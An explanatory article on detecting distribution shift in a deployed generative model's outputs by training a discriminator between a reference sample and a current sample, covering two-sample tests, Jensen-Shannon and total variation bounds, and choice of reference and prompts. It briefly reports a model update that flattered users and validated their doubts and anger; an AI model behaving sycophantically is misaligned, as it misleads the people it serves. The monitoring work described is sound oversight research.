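# Using trained discriminators to detect distribution shift in the outputs of generative models

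## What a discriminator monitor compares

A discriminator monitor detects change in the outputs of a deployed generative model, a system that produces new text, images or other data. An operator keeps a sample of outputs from a time when the model worked as intended (the reference sample) and collects a second sample from the period under test (the current sample). The operator then trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell which sample an output came from. If the discriminator succeeds on outputs it was not trained on, the model no longer produces its outputs with the same frequencies as before, a change called distribution shift.

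The method belongs to statistics as much as to machine learning. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) credit a 2003 paper by Friedman with the idea of using a classifier to decide whether two samples come from the same source. The word "discriminator" comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method for training generative models.

### Generative models as distributions

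A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this step for the company's model, Claude, which calculates a probability for each possible next word before the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, so a full description of the model's behaviour on one prompt lists every possible reply with its probability. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) writes this distribution as P(y | x), the probability of completion y given prompt x. A second distribution, π(x), gives the frequency of each prompt. Anyone who collects prompts with their completions is sampling from the product π(x)P(y | x).

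Nobody can write that list out. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10¹²⁷⁷ possible sequences of 250 tokens. Almost all of them have negligible probability, but there are still far too many others to list. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) distinguishes prescribed models, which come with a formula for the probability of an output, from implicit models, which specify only a procedure for generating outputs. A language model is a prescribed model for its owner, who can compute the probability of any given text. For most customers it is effectively an implicit model, because they reach it through an API (an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies), and few public APIs return the probabilities. A method that needs only samples works for both the owner and these customers.

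For example, a customer-support assistant might reply to each message with an answer, a question or a refusal. When its operator approved it, the shares of these replies were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Some months later, they were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

A single exchange would not reveal this. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) criticises the common practice of querying a model once, changing something, querying it again and comparing the two replies. The paper is about changes to the prompt, but its objection also applies to changes in the model, because each reply is one random draw. Suppose the assistant's shares hold for every request. Two replies by the approved assistant to the same request then differ in kind 62% of the time (1 − 0.5² − 0.3² − 0.2²), compared with 65% for one reply from the approved assistant and one from the later assistant. A disagreement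 between two replies is therefore almost no evidence of a change, so a monitor has to compare whole distributions.

If there are only three kinds of reply, an operator could count how often each occurs. *RADE* (2026), a framework for safer language-model systems, takes a similar approach. It reduces each reply to an outcome such as answer, abstain or escalate, and measures how often two consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request. *RADE* acknowledges that this measure misses changes in the content of an answer as long as the reply remains an answer. If the support assistant began to quote the wrong refund period, the shares of its three kinds of reply would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A discriminator can take the full text as input, so the operator does not have to specify in advance how replies might change.

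### Classifiers and two-sample tests

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign new ones to classes. A monitor's training data needs no manual labelling, because the operator already knows which sample each output came from. The discriminator usually gives each output a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that it came from one sample rather than the other. A flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and label them all correctly even when both samples come from the same source. The operator therefore sets some outputs aside before training and measures accuracy only on these. If the distribution has not changed and the held-out outputs are split equally between the two samples, accuracy should be close to one half.

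*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) used such a classifier to train a generative model. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into an output such as an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to label images correctly and updating the generator to produce images that the discriminator labels wrongly. Ideally, the generator ends up reproducing the data distribution, and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the loss of the best possible discriminator determines a divergence between the two distributions, a number that is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ. A monitor uses only the discriminator. Its two samples stay fixed during training,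 so the discriminator can be trained to completion, which would take too much computation at every step of a GAN.

A two-sample test assesses whether an accuracy of, say, 53% is evidence that two samples come from different distributions. The null hypothesis is that they come from the same one. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. The operator then computes a statistic from the samples, here the held-out accuracy, and calculates the probability of a value at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If this probability is below the false-alarm rate, the test rejects the null hypothesis. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when a given change has occurred, and it depends on the size of the change and the number of held-out outputs.

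Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the procedure on papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference. When both samples came from the same subject category, their neural-network discriminator raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials. When the categories differed, they report a power of 1.00 for every pair they tested, with held-out sets of 138 to 394 examples. But papers on different subjects differ in much of their vocabulary, whereas the support assistant has only shifted a tenth of its replies from one kind to another. A test that almost always detects the first difference may well miss the second, so the absence of an alarm does not establish that nothing has changed.

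### Why deployed outputs change

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists the modifications that a deployed language model can undergo. Some, such as fine-tuning (further training on new data), reinforcement learning, and distillation into a smaller model, change the model itself. Others change only its instructions or the system that runs it.

Fine-tuning a model for one task tends to change its outputs on others. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on computer code, then had it continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. Their test, which compares strings directly instead of training a classifier, distinguished its outputs from the original model's more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A change on a larger scale followed an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April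 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

A discriminator does not require anyone to have thought of sycophancy beforehand. But it would probably have raised an alarm for any update of that size, including a good one, because updates are meant to change the outputs. For a planned release, the useful result is information about what changed.

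A monitor's alarm is more useful when no one has announced a change to the model. Providers sometimes quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (model services reached through an API) that offered Llama models, and found that the outputs of 11 followed a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. Their test could not determine whether quantization was the cause.

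A system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation, can do similar damage without changing the weights. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, telling it to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. The company removed the line on 20 April.

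Faulty infrastructure is harder to detect because it may affect only a small part of the traffic. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. Anthropic says this affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and that its evaluations did not capture the degradation. The early phase would also have been hard to detect with a discriminator. Suppose 1,000 reference replies are compared with 1,000 current ones, 8 of which come from the wrong servers. A discriminator that identified all 8 and assigned everything else to the reference sample would be right 1,008 times out of 2,000, or 50.4%, and no other rule has a higher expected accuracy. If 16% of the current replies came from the wrong servers, the highest expected accuracy would be 58%.

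Finally, the users may change while the system stays the same. OpenAI observed that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on failures of measurement in AI systems, accordingly separates silent updates by a provider from drift in the inputs. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the first changes P(y | x) and the second changes π(x), and both change the product. The support assistant shows how completely the two can be confused. Suppose now that its requests come in two kinds:

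| | Answers | Questions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Refund requests | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If a quarter of requests concern refunds, the overall shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If refund requests rise to half, the shares become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, although the assistant treats each kind of request as before. A discriminator that receives only the replies cannot distinguish this case from a change in the assistant itself.

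Complaints are the other obvious source of warning. They prompted both of Anthropic's investigations, though in each case the company at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Complaints can also rise when the system has not changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, examines 1,260,967 votes on pairs of unchanged models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. According to *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a report on the paper in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pairs rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The voters' standards had changed, whereas a stored reference sample stays the same.

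### The monitoring loop

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set out most of the procedure for a neighbouring problem, detecting change in the images that reach an image classifier. Applied to the outputs of a generative model, it runs as follows:

1. Collect a current sample under the same conditions as the reference sample.
2. Split both samples in two, and train the discriminator on the first halves.
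3. Score the held-out halves with the trained discriminator.
4. Compare the result with a threshold that matches the chosen false-alarm rate.
5. If the result exceeds the threshold, investigate what changed and whether it does harm.

The operator can collect the reference sample once but has to repeat the other steps for as long as the system is in use. Chauvin and colleagues therefore stress that the repeated steps must be cheap.

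If each held-out half for the support assistant contains 1,000 replies, the best available rule assigns refusals to the current sample and answers to the reference sample, and guesses at random for questions, which are equally common in both. On average, it correctly classifies 650 of the reference replies (500 answers and half of the 300 questions) and 450 of the current ones (300 refusals and half of the 300 questions). Its accuracy is therefore 1,100 out of 2,000, or 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. A well-trained discriminator learns this rule from the labels alone, without any instruction to look at refusals.

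After an alarm, the operator still has to find out whether the shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many shifts are benign. They propose ranking the examples by the discriminator's confidence and inspecting those it most confidently assigns to the new data. Here those would be refusals, which the operator would have to read alongside the requests that led to them. The assistant may be turning away customers it ought to help, or more customers may be asking for refunds that the company does not give. In the first case, the operator repairs the assistant and keeps the old reference sample. In the second, the operator may accept the new shares and use the newer replies as the reference sample for the next round.

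## How a discriminator's loss measures divergence

On average, a well-trained discriminator classifies 55% of the support assistant's held-out replies correctly. This accuracy determines the total variation distance between the old and new replies, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any one set of outputs. The distance is 0.10 because the share of refusals rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and no set of replies changed by more.

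Training rarely maximises accuracy directly, because a small change in a score usually leaves accuracy unchanged, and gradient-based training needs a quantity that responds to small changes. Training instead minimises a loss, which penalises each score according to its distance from the correct label. The original GAN loss corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and other losses correspond to other divergences.

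### The best possible discriminator

Let p(x) be the probability of an output x in the reference distribution and q(x) its probability in the current one. Here x stands for whatever the discriminator receives, which may be a reply alone or a prompt together with its reply. A high score D(x) points to the reference sample. Applied to these two samples, the objective that Goodfellow and colleagues gave their discriminator is

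V(D) = E_p[ln D(x)] + E_q[ln(1 − D(x))],

where E_p and E_q are averages over reference and current outputs. The first average rises when reference outputs get higher scores, and the second rises when current outputs get lower ones. Neither can exceed zero.

As a sum over outputs, V(D) consists of one term for each x: p(x) ln D(x) + q(x) ln(1 − D(x)). If the discriminator can give any score to any output, each term can be maximised separately. For a single output, write a for p(x), b for q(x) and y for D(x). The term a ln y + b ln(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which is positive for small y, negative for large y, and zero at y = a/(a + b). The best possible discriminator is therefore

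D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

For the support assistant, D* gives answers a score of about 0.56 (0.5/0.9), questions 0.5 and refusals 0.4. None of these scores is near 0 or 1, because all three kinds of reply are common in both samples. A score of 0.4 means that 40% of the refusals in a pool of equal numbers of old and new replies would be old.

The same scores determine the density ratio, which is how many times more probable an output is under one distribution than under the other. Dividing D*(x) by 1 − D*(x) gives p(x)/q(x), which is 1.25 for answers and 0.67 for refusals. A classifier trained only on samples labeled by source can therefore estimate this ratio for a long text without calculating either probability.

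### From cross-entropy to the Jensen-Shannon divergence

Most software minimises a loss instead of maximising an objective. The balanced cross-entropy is V(D) with its sign reversed and its size halved:

L(D) = −½ E_p[ln D(x)] − ½ E_q[ln(1 − D(x))].

A discriminator that gives every output a score of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, whatever the two distributions are. To find the lowest possible loss, let m(x) be the average of p(x) and q(x). Then D*(x) equals half of p(x)/m(x), and 1 − D*(x) equals half of q(x)/m(x). Substituting these into L gives

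L(D*) = ln 2 − ½ E_p[ln(p(x)/m(x))] − ½ E_q[ln(q(x)/m(x))].

Each remaining average is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two distributions assign to an output, taken over outputs drawn from the first distribution. Half the sum of the two divergences is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), so the lowest possible loss is ln 2 − JSD. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the equivalent result that the maximum of V is −ln 4 + 2 JSD. The JSD is largest, at ln 2, when the distributions have no output in common.

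For the support assistant, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the average distribution is 0.0081 for the reference replies and 0.0076 for the current ones. The JSD is about 0.0078 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the lowest achievable loss is about 0.685. Although refusals have become 50% more common, this loss is only 1.1% below that of a discriminator that has learned nothing. Someone watching the loss during training could easily think the discriminator had failed to learn.

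When small shifts accumulate, their combined JSD can also exceed the sum of their separate JSDs. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes that the square root of JSD is a metric, so the root for two successive shifts combined is at most the sum of their separate roots. If the assistant shifted twice by 0.0078 nats, the total could therefore reach 0.031 nats, four times the divergence of either shift.

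These formulas give both samples equal weight, whatever their sizes. Suppose an operator has 9,000 reference replies and 1,000 current ones and averages the loss over all 10,000. A discriminator that gives every reply a 0.9 probability of being a reference reply then has a loss of 0.325, far below ln 2, although it cannot tell the two samples apart. To avoid this error, the operator can average the loss within each sample and then take the mean of the two averages.

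### Estimating the loss from held-out outputs

No operator knows D*. But L(D*) is the lowest possible loss, so every other discriminator has a loss at least as high, and

ln 2 − L(D) ≤ JSD.

Any discriminator therefore provides a lower bound on the divergence. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) adds that the bound equals the divergence only if the discriminator is optimal. The gap depends on how far the discriminator's scores are from those of the optimal discriminator D*, and overconfident scores can make the bound useless.

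Suppose a discriminator scores the assistant's answers 0.7, questions 0.5 and refusals 0.3. It ranks the three kinds of reply correctly, so its accuracy is the best possible, 55%. But its loss is 0.712, which is above ln 2, so the lower bound on the divergence is −0.019. Moving the scores towards 0.5, by an amount chosen on separate data, would recover most of the 0.0078 nats of divergence that the bound misses.

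L(D) is a population loss, an average over everything the two systems could produce, so an operator can only estimate it. The training loss is no substitute, because a discriminator that memorises its training examples can reach a loss of zero, which would suggest a divergence of ln 2 where none exists. This can happen when the two training sets have no examples in common. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) proved in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* that, for continuous data such as images, there is probability 1 that a training set of real examples and one of generated examples share no element, even if their distributions are identical. Two samples of text can share short stock replies but seldom share long ones.

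This does not require an unusually large network either. Thanh-Tung and colleagues calculate that a network with one hidden layer and between a few million and a few hundred million parameters, comparable in size to the discriminators people use, can separate real training sets. In their experiment with two overlapping Gaussian distributions, a small network trained for 10,000 steps still overfitted when they gave it more examples.

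Because the discriminator is fixed after training, its average loss on held-out outputs has an ordinary standard error, provided those outputs are independent of one another and of the training data. With 1,000 held-out replies from each sample, the assistant's best discriminator gives an estimated bound of 0.0078 nats on average, with a standard error of about 0.0028. A typical one-sided 95% confidence interval therefore starts at 0.0032 and excludes zero. With 100 replies from each sample, the standard error rises to 0.0088, which is larger than the divergence.

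This interval can also be used to test for shift. If the distribution has not shifted, the population loss of any fixed discriminator is at least ln 2, so the lower end of a 95% interval should exceed zero in no more than about 5% of comparisons.

Very confident scores make the estimate unstable. A reference reply with a score of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum of losses, ten times as much as a score of 0.5 would add. Restricting all scores to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 limits this effect. The restricted scores still define a discriminator, so the lower bound remains valid.

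### Accuracy, AUC and total variation

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the link between accuracy and total variation by considering one output at a time. The derivation is for essays equally likely to come from a person or an AI system, but the same argument applies to old and new replies. The best rule assigns each output to the distribution in which it is more probable. The rule is wrong when the output came from the other distribution, so each output adds half of the smaller of its two probabilities to the error rate. For the assistant's replies, these contributions add up to 0.45, so the best possible accuracy is 55%.

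Total variation (TV) is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all outputs. The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus half of their difference, so the lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV), and

best accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

An accuracy of A therefore implies a total variation of at least 2A − 1, provided A gives both samples equal weight and has no sampling error. Schnell adds that a cruder score can reduce the separation between two distributions but cannot increase it. The assistant's 0.10 is based only on the kind of reply, so it is a lower bound on the total variation between the full replies. If the assistant had also begun to quote the wrong refund period, the full total variation could be much larger.

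Accuracy depends on a single cut-off between high and low scores, while the AUC takes all cut-offs into account. The AUC is the probability that a random reference output scores above a random current one, with ties counted as half. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) points out that ranking outputs by the density ratio maximises the AUC. For the assistant, this means ranking answers above questions and questions above refusals. A random old reply ranks above a random new one with probability 0.39, and the two tie with probability 0.35, so the best AUC is 0.39 + 0.35/2 = 0.565.

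Total variation limits the AUC as well. At any cut-off, the outputs with higher scores form a set, and the probabilities that p and q give to this set differ by at most TV. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the reference share above the cut-off against the current share, as the cut-off moves. This curve can never be more than TV above the diagonal, nor above 1, and the area under those two limits gives

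AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, credit this bound to Sadasivan and colleagues. They also claim that a detector based on the density ratio always attains it, which is too strong. At a total variation of 0.10 the bound is 0.595, but the assistant's best AUC is 0.565 because its ROC curve is the full 0.10 above the diagonal at only some cut-offs.

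A different kind of shift does attain the bound. Suppose a tenth of the approved assistant's replies disappeared and replies it had never given took their place, while all others remained as frequent as before. The total variation would again be 0.10, but the other measures would differ:

| | Shares change from 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | A tenth of replies replaced by new ones |
|---|---|---|
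| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best accuracy | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best AUC | 0.565 | 0.595 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.0078 | 0.0693 |
| Best balanced cross-entropy | 0.685 | 0.624 |

The JSD is almost nine times as large in the second column because the discriminator can assign probability 0 or 1 to the replies that occur in only one sample, and cross-entropy is lower when correct predictions are more confident. Accuracy counts a correct label equally whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99. In general, the JSD lies between TV²/2 and TV ln 2, so neither the JSD nor the total variation determines the other.

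An operator can also use the AUC bound to estimate the minimum total variation. An AUC above one half implies a total variation of at least 1 − √(2 − 2 AUC), which is 0.067 for the assistant's AUC of 0.565. Chen and Lei also quote a bound showing that the best AUC exceeds one half by at least TV/2, with total variation defined as above. They use the held-out AUC as a test statistic and note that it is approximately normal for large samples, so it also has a confidence interval.

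An AUC of 0.565 is of little use for deciding whether a single reply is old or new. Monitoring is easier because the operator can test many replies together. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation between batches of n independent outputs approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, as long as it is above zero for a single output. For the assistant, their formula gives a total variation above 0.999 between batches of 1,000 replies. Someone who knew both distributions could almost always tell which one a batch came from, but an operator who has to learn the difference from samples needs more data.

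### Other losses and other divergences

Cross-entropy and accuracy are two cases of a more general relationship. Total variation, the JSD and the Kullback-Leibler divergence are all f-divergences, which average some function of the density ratio r(x) = p(x)/q(x):

D_f = E_q[f(r(x))],

where f is convex (it curves upwards) and f(1) = 0. A convex function is never below any of its tangent lines. For a line of slope t, this means f(u) ≥ tu − f\*(t), where f\*(t), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u. An operator who does not know r(x) can choose a slope T(x) for each output and average the inequality over q, which gives

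D_f ≥ E_p[T(x)] − E_q[f\*(T(x))].

The right-hand side contains only averages, which we can estimate from samples without knowing the underlying probabilities. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008) proved in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* that this lower bound holds for any class of functions T. If f is smooth, the bound equals the divergence when the class contains the slope of f at r(x). The optimal T, like D*, therefore depends on the output only through the density ratio.

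For the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, the bound becomes E_p[ln g(x)] − E_q[g(x)] + 1, where g is any positive function, and the best g is the density ratio. The assistant's value is 0.030 nats. A drawback of this divergence for monitoring is that it is infinite if the reference sample contains outputs that the current system can never produce. With p and q exchanged, it is infinite if the system begins to produce something entirely new. The JSD stays below ln 2 in both cases.

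Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, turned the bound into a family of GAN objectives and tested it on a problem where they could calculate the true divergence. They fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to estimate the divergence. The lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence any single Gaussian could achieve was 0.2831, and the network's estimate was 0.2801. For the Jeffrey divergence, the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions, the estimate was 0.5151 against a true minimum of 0.5705. Both estimates were too low, as expected from a lower bound, the first by 1% and the second by 10%, even though the data had only one dimension.

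The same experiment shows that the choice of divergence can decide which of two shifts counts as larger. A Gaussian fitted with the Kullback-Leibler divergence was closer to the mixture than one fitted with its reverse when measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (0.2808 against 0.3518), but farther from it when measured by the JSD (0.1314 against 0.1228). An operator ranking months by the size of their shift therefore has to use the same divergence for all of them.

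Most operators will start from a classification loss instead of a function f. *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses* (Welfert, Kurri and colleagues, 2023) proves a two-way correspondence between f-divergences and losses for classifiers that output probabilities. It describes a family of losses with one adjustable parameter, α. Setting α to 1 gives cross-entropy and the JSD, while α = ½ gives the Hellinger divergence, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. As α grows without limit, the loss approaches the probability of a wrong label, and the divergence approaches total variation. The paper also proves that if one symmetric f-divergence tends to zero, all the others do too. The choice of loss affects how strongly a monitor responds to different changes, but with a perfect discriminator, any of these losses would show whether there is a change.

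### Wasserstein distance and neural net distance

An f-divergence does not account for how similar two outputs are. If an update added a space to the end of every reply, and no earlier reply had ended with one, the total variation would be 1, the same as if the assistant had switched to another language. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, given a chosen measure of distance between outputs. Under most sensible measures, a trailing space would add little to it.

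A Wasserstein distance is meaningful only with the scale used to compute it. Suppose the operator places answers at 0, questions at 1 and refusals at 2 on a scale of unhelpfulness. A tenth of the assistant's replies has to move from 0 to 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. If every two kinds of reply were 1 apart instead, the distance would be 0.1, the same as the total variation.

To estimate this distance from samples, an operator can train a critic, a network whose output need not be a probability. The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference a critic can achieve between its average outputs on the two samples if its slope never exceeds 1, meaning that its outputs for any two texts differ by no more than the distance between them. For the assistant, the position on the scale is an optimal critic, with an average of 0.7 for the old replies and 0.9 for the new ones. Without the slope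 limit, a critic could multiply its outputs by any factor, so the estimate could be any distance. Welfert and colleagues list two common ways to enforce the limit: restricting the size of the network's weights and adding a penalty for steep slopes.

In practice, neither a discriminator nor a critic can represent every function that these definitions allow. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, therefore defined a distance for the networks that people actually train. Let F be a fixed class of networks with scores between 0 and 1, for example all networks with a given architecture and a bounded number of parameters. The neural net distance is the largest difference in average score that any network in the class can produce between the two distributions:

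d_F(p, q) = max over D in F of |E_p[D(x)] − E_q[D(x)]|.

Strictly, d_F is a supremum, because there may be no network in F that attains the largest value. If F contained every function with values between 0 and 1, d_F would equal the total variation distance. For a smaller class, d_F cannot exceed that distance.

This restriction makes it possible to estimate the distance from finite samples. Arora and colleagues proved that the estimate is close to the true value, with high probability, once the number of examples somewhat exceeds the number of discriminator parameters multiplied by a factor that depends on the required precision. The JSD has no such guarantee, because they showed that it is always ln 2 between a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution and a finite sample from it, the same as between two distributions that don't overlap.

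A drawback of the neural net distance is that it can be close to zero for very different distributions. For example, suppose the class of networks can detect only whether a reply is a question. Questions made up 30% of the assistant's replies both before and after the change, so the neural net distance is zero, although the total variation is 0.10.

### Positive readings and readings near zero

The total variation and the neural net distance are both maxima over a set of discriminators, and the JSD is ln 2 minus the lowest loss that any discriminator can achieve. Training yields one discriminator, which may be far from the best. Apart from sampling error, a monitor's estimate is therefore at most the true divergence.

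If the confidence interval for the bound lies above zero, we can therefore conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that the two distributions differ, even if the discriminator is not optimal, well calibrated or particularly good. Chen and Lei make the same point about the classifier in their test, which needs to find only some difference between the samples. But the difference may come from the prompts or the way the operator collected the samples rather than the model.

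A divergence estimate near zero may mean that the distributions are equal. It may also mean that the held-out samples are too small to reveal a modest difference, that the network is too weak to represent the difference, or that training stopped before finding it. If the estimate comes from the loss, overconfident scores may have raised the loss enough to hide a real ability to separate the samples, as with the discriminator whose accuracy was 55% and whose bound was negative. Checking accuracy or AUC as well as the loss would reveal this last problem.

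A low AUC can easily seem reassuring. In *ICare-DT*, a recent medical example, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) added simulated treatment responses to real intensive-care records, then trained a classifier to tell the resulting records from real ones. They had decided in advance to accept the simulated data if the AUC was below 0.75, and it was 0.572. If that AUC is exact, the total variation is at least 0.075. An AUC just under the threshold would also have passed, although it would have implied a total variation of at least 0.29. The support assistant, with a best AUC of 0.565, would have passed this audit too, even though its refusals had risen by half. Li and colleagues describe their audit of a related simulated dataset as weak evidence.

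If a monitor gives a lower bound of 0.004 nats in March and 0.008 in June, the divergence may have doubled, or the June discriminator may have come closer to its optimum. Using the same architecture, sample sizes and training procedure each time makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because a discriminator can learn some changes more easily than others.

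## Choosing the reference sample, the prompts and the representation

A divergence measures the difference between two distributions, and the operator chooses which two. Before training a discriminator, the operator has to decide where the reference sample comes from, which prompts to use, and how to represent the outputs for the discriminator. Even a perfectly trained discriminator is of little use if it measures an irrelevant difference.

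### Three kinds of reference

An operator can compare the current sample with human writing or training data, with stored outputs, or with fresh outputs from a pinned copy. A pinned copy is the approved version kept running with its weights, instructions and settings frozen.

| Reference sample | Question it answers | What else can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Human or training data | Does the model match its target? | Differences in subject matter |
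| Stored outputs of the approved version | Has the system changed since approval? | Changes in what users ask |
| Fresh outputs of a pinned copy on the same prompts | Has the system changed, with the prompts held equal? | Differences between the servers running the two versions |

Real data is the right reference for a model that is supposed to imitate it, such as a generator of synthetic medical records. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest comparing the generated outputs once with the training data and once with real data withheld from training. If the model has not memorised its training data, the two comparisons should give similar results.

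Human writing is a poor reference for detecting drift, because classifiers already separate it from model text almost perfectly. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the paper's authors, caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and flagged about 0.01% of the English human ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only an instruction and the document, did equally well. In a smaller check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI-written texts.

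The difference between the two rates that Desai and colleagues report implies a total variation distance of about 0.97 or more for their mix of texts. The distance cannot exceed 1, so it can barely grow if the model moves further from human writing. This is called saturation. Suppose the approved support assistant ended every reply with a phrase that no human agent uses. The total variation distance between its replies and the agents' would be 1, the AUC 1 and the JSD ln 2. If refusals then rose from 20% to 30% of its replies, none of these values would change. Comparing the new replies with the assistant's own stored replies would give a total variation distance of at least 0.10.

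A real rise or fall in the outputs' distance from human writing is still evidence that the outputs have changed. By the triangle inequality, that distance cannot move by more than the distance between the old and new outputs. But the outputs can change a lot while their distance from human writing stays constant. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that a classifier could score perfectly against GANs of different quality, and recommended either restricting the classifier or measuring the area under its training curve. For detecting drift, choosing a closer reference is simpler.

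Stored outputs are the natural choice of reference sample for a customer who has only API access. Chauvin and colleagues design their test for such customers. Its initialization stage records the API's behaviour, and its detection stage compares later behaviour with that record. They point out that the type of graphics processor, its driver software and compiler optimizations can all affect outputs. An alarm could therefore come from a change anywhere in the service, not necessarily in the weights.

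A pinned copy requires a version that remains available and identifiable. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared seven Claude models on 25 prompts through Anthropic's web interface. The interface gave no fixed version identifiers, so the researchers had to rely on the displayed model names and the time of each test. Anyone who holds a model's weights can keep a copy indefinitely and use it to check whether different providers serve the same model.

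If the pinned copy runs on the same servers as the current version, a fault in those servers may alter both samples equally. Comparing the two could then miss a routing error like the one that affected Claude in August 2025, whereas comparing the current outputs with ones stored before the fault would reveal it. An operator with the resources to keep both references should therefore do so. If the current system's outputs differ from the stored outputs on the same prompts, but not from the pinned copy's outputs, the servers are the likely cause.

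### A change in prompts or a change in the model

Suppose 30% of the requests to a general assistant are about coding. The assistant includes a block of code in 90% of its replies to these requests and in 10% of its other replies, so 34% of all replies contain code (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). If coding requests rise to 40% of traffic, the share of replies containing code rises to 42%, even though the assistant treats every request as before. A discriminator that checks only for blocks of code can then reach 54% accuracy.

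A discriminator given whole replies can do slightly better. Let C be the distribution of replies to coding requests and N the distribution of all other replies. The reference distribution is 0.3C + 0.7N and the current one is 0.4C + 0.6N, so they differ by 0.1(C − N), and the total variation distance between them is a tenth of that between C and N. If replies about code almost never resemble other replies, the distance between the reference and current distributions is nearly 0.10 and the best accuracy is nearly 55%, the same as for the support assistant whose refusals rose by half. With 1,000 held-out replies from each period, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points, so a well-trained discriminator would almost certainly raise an alarm.

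Fixed prompts remove this effect. The operator writes a list of, say, 300 coding requests and 700 others, and sends it to the assistant at approval and again in every later period. If the assistant has not changed, about 34% of the replies contain code each time, whatever users are asking. The list holds π(x) constant, so the product π(x)P(y | x) changes only if P(y | x) does. If the discriminator receives each prompt with its reply, the total variation distance between the two samples' distributions is the average, over all prompts on the list, of the distance between the distributions of old and new replies to each prompt.

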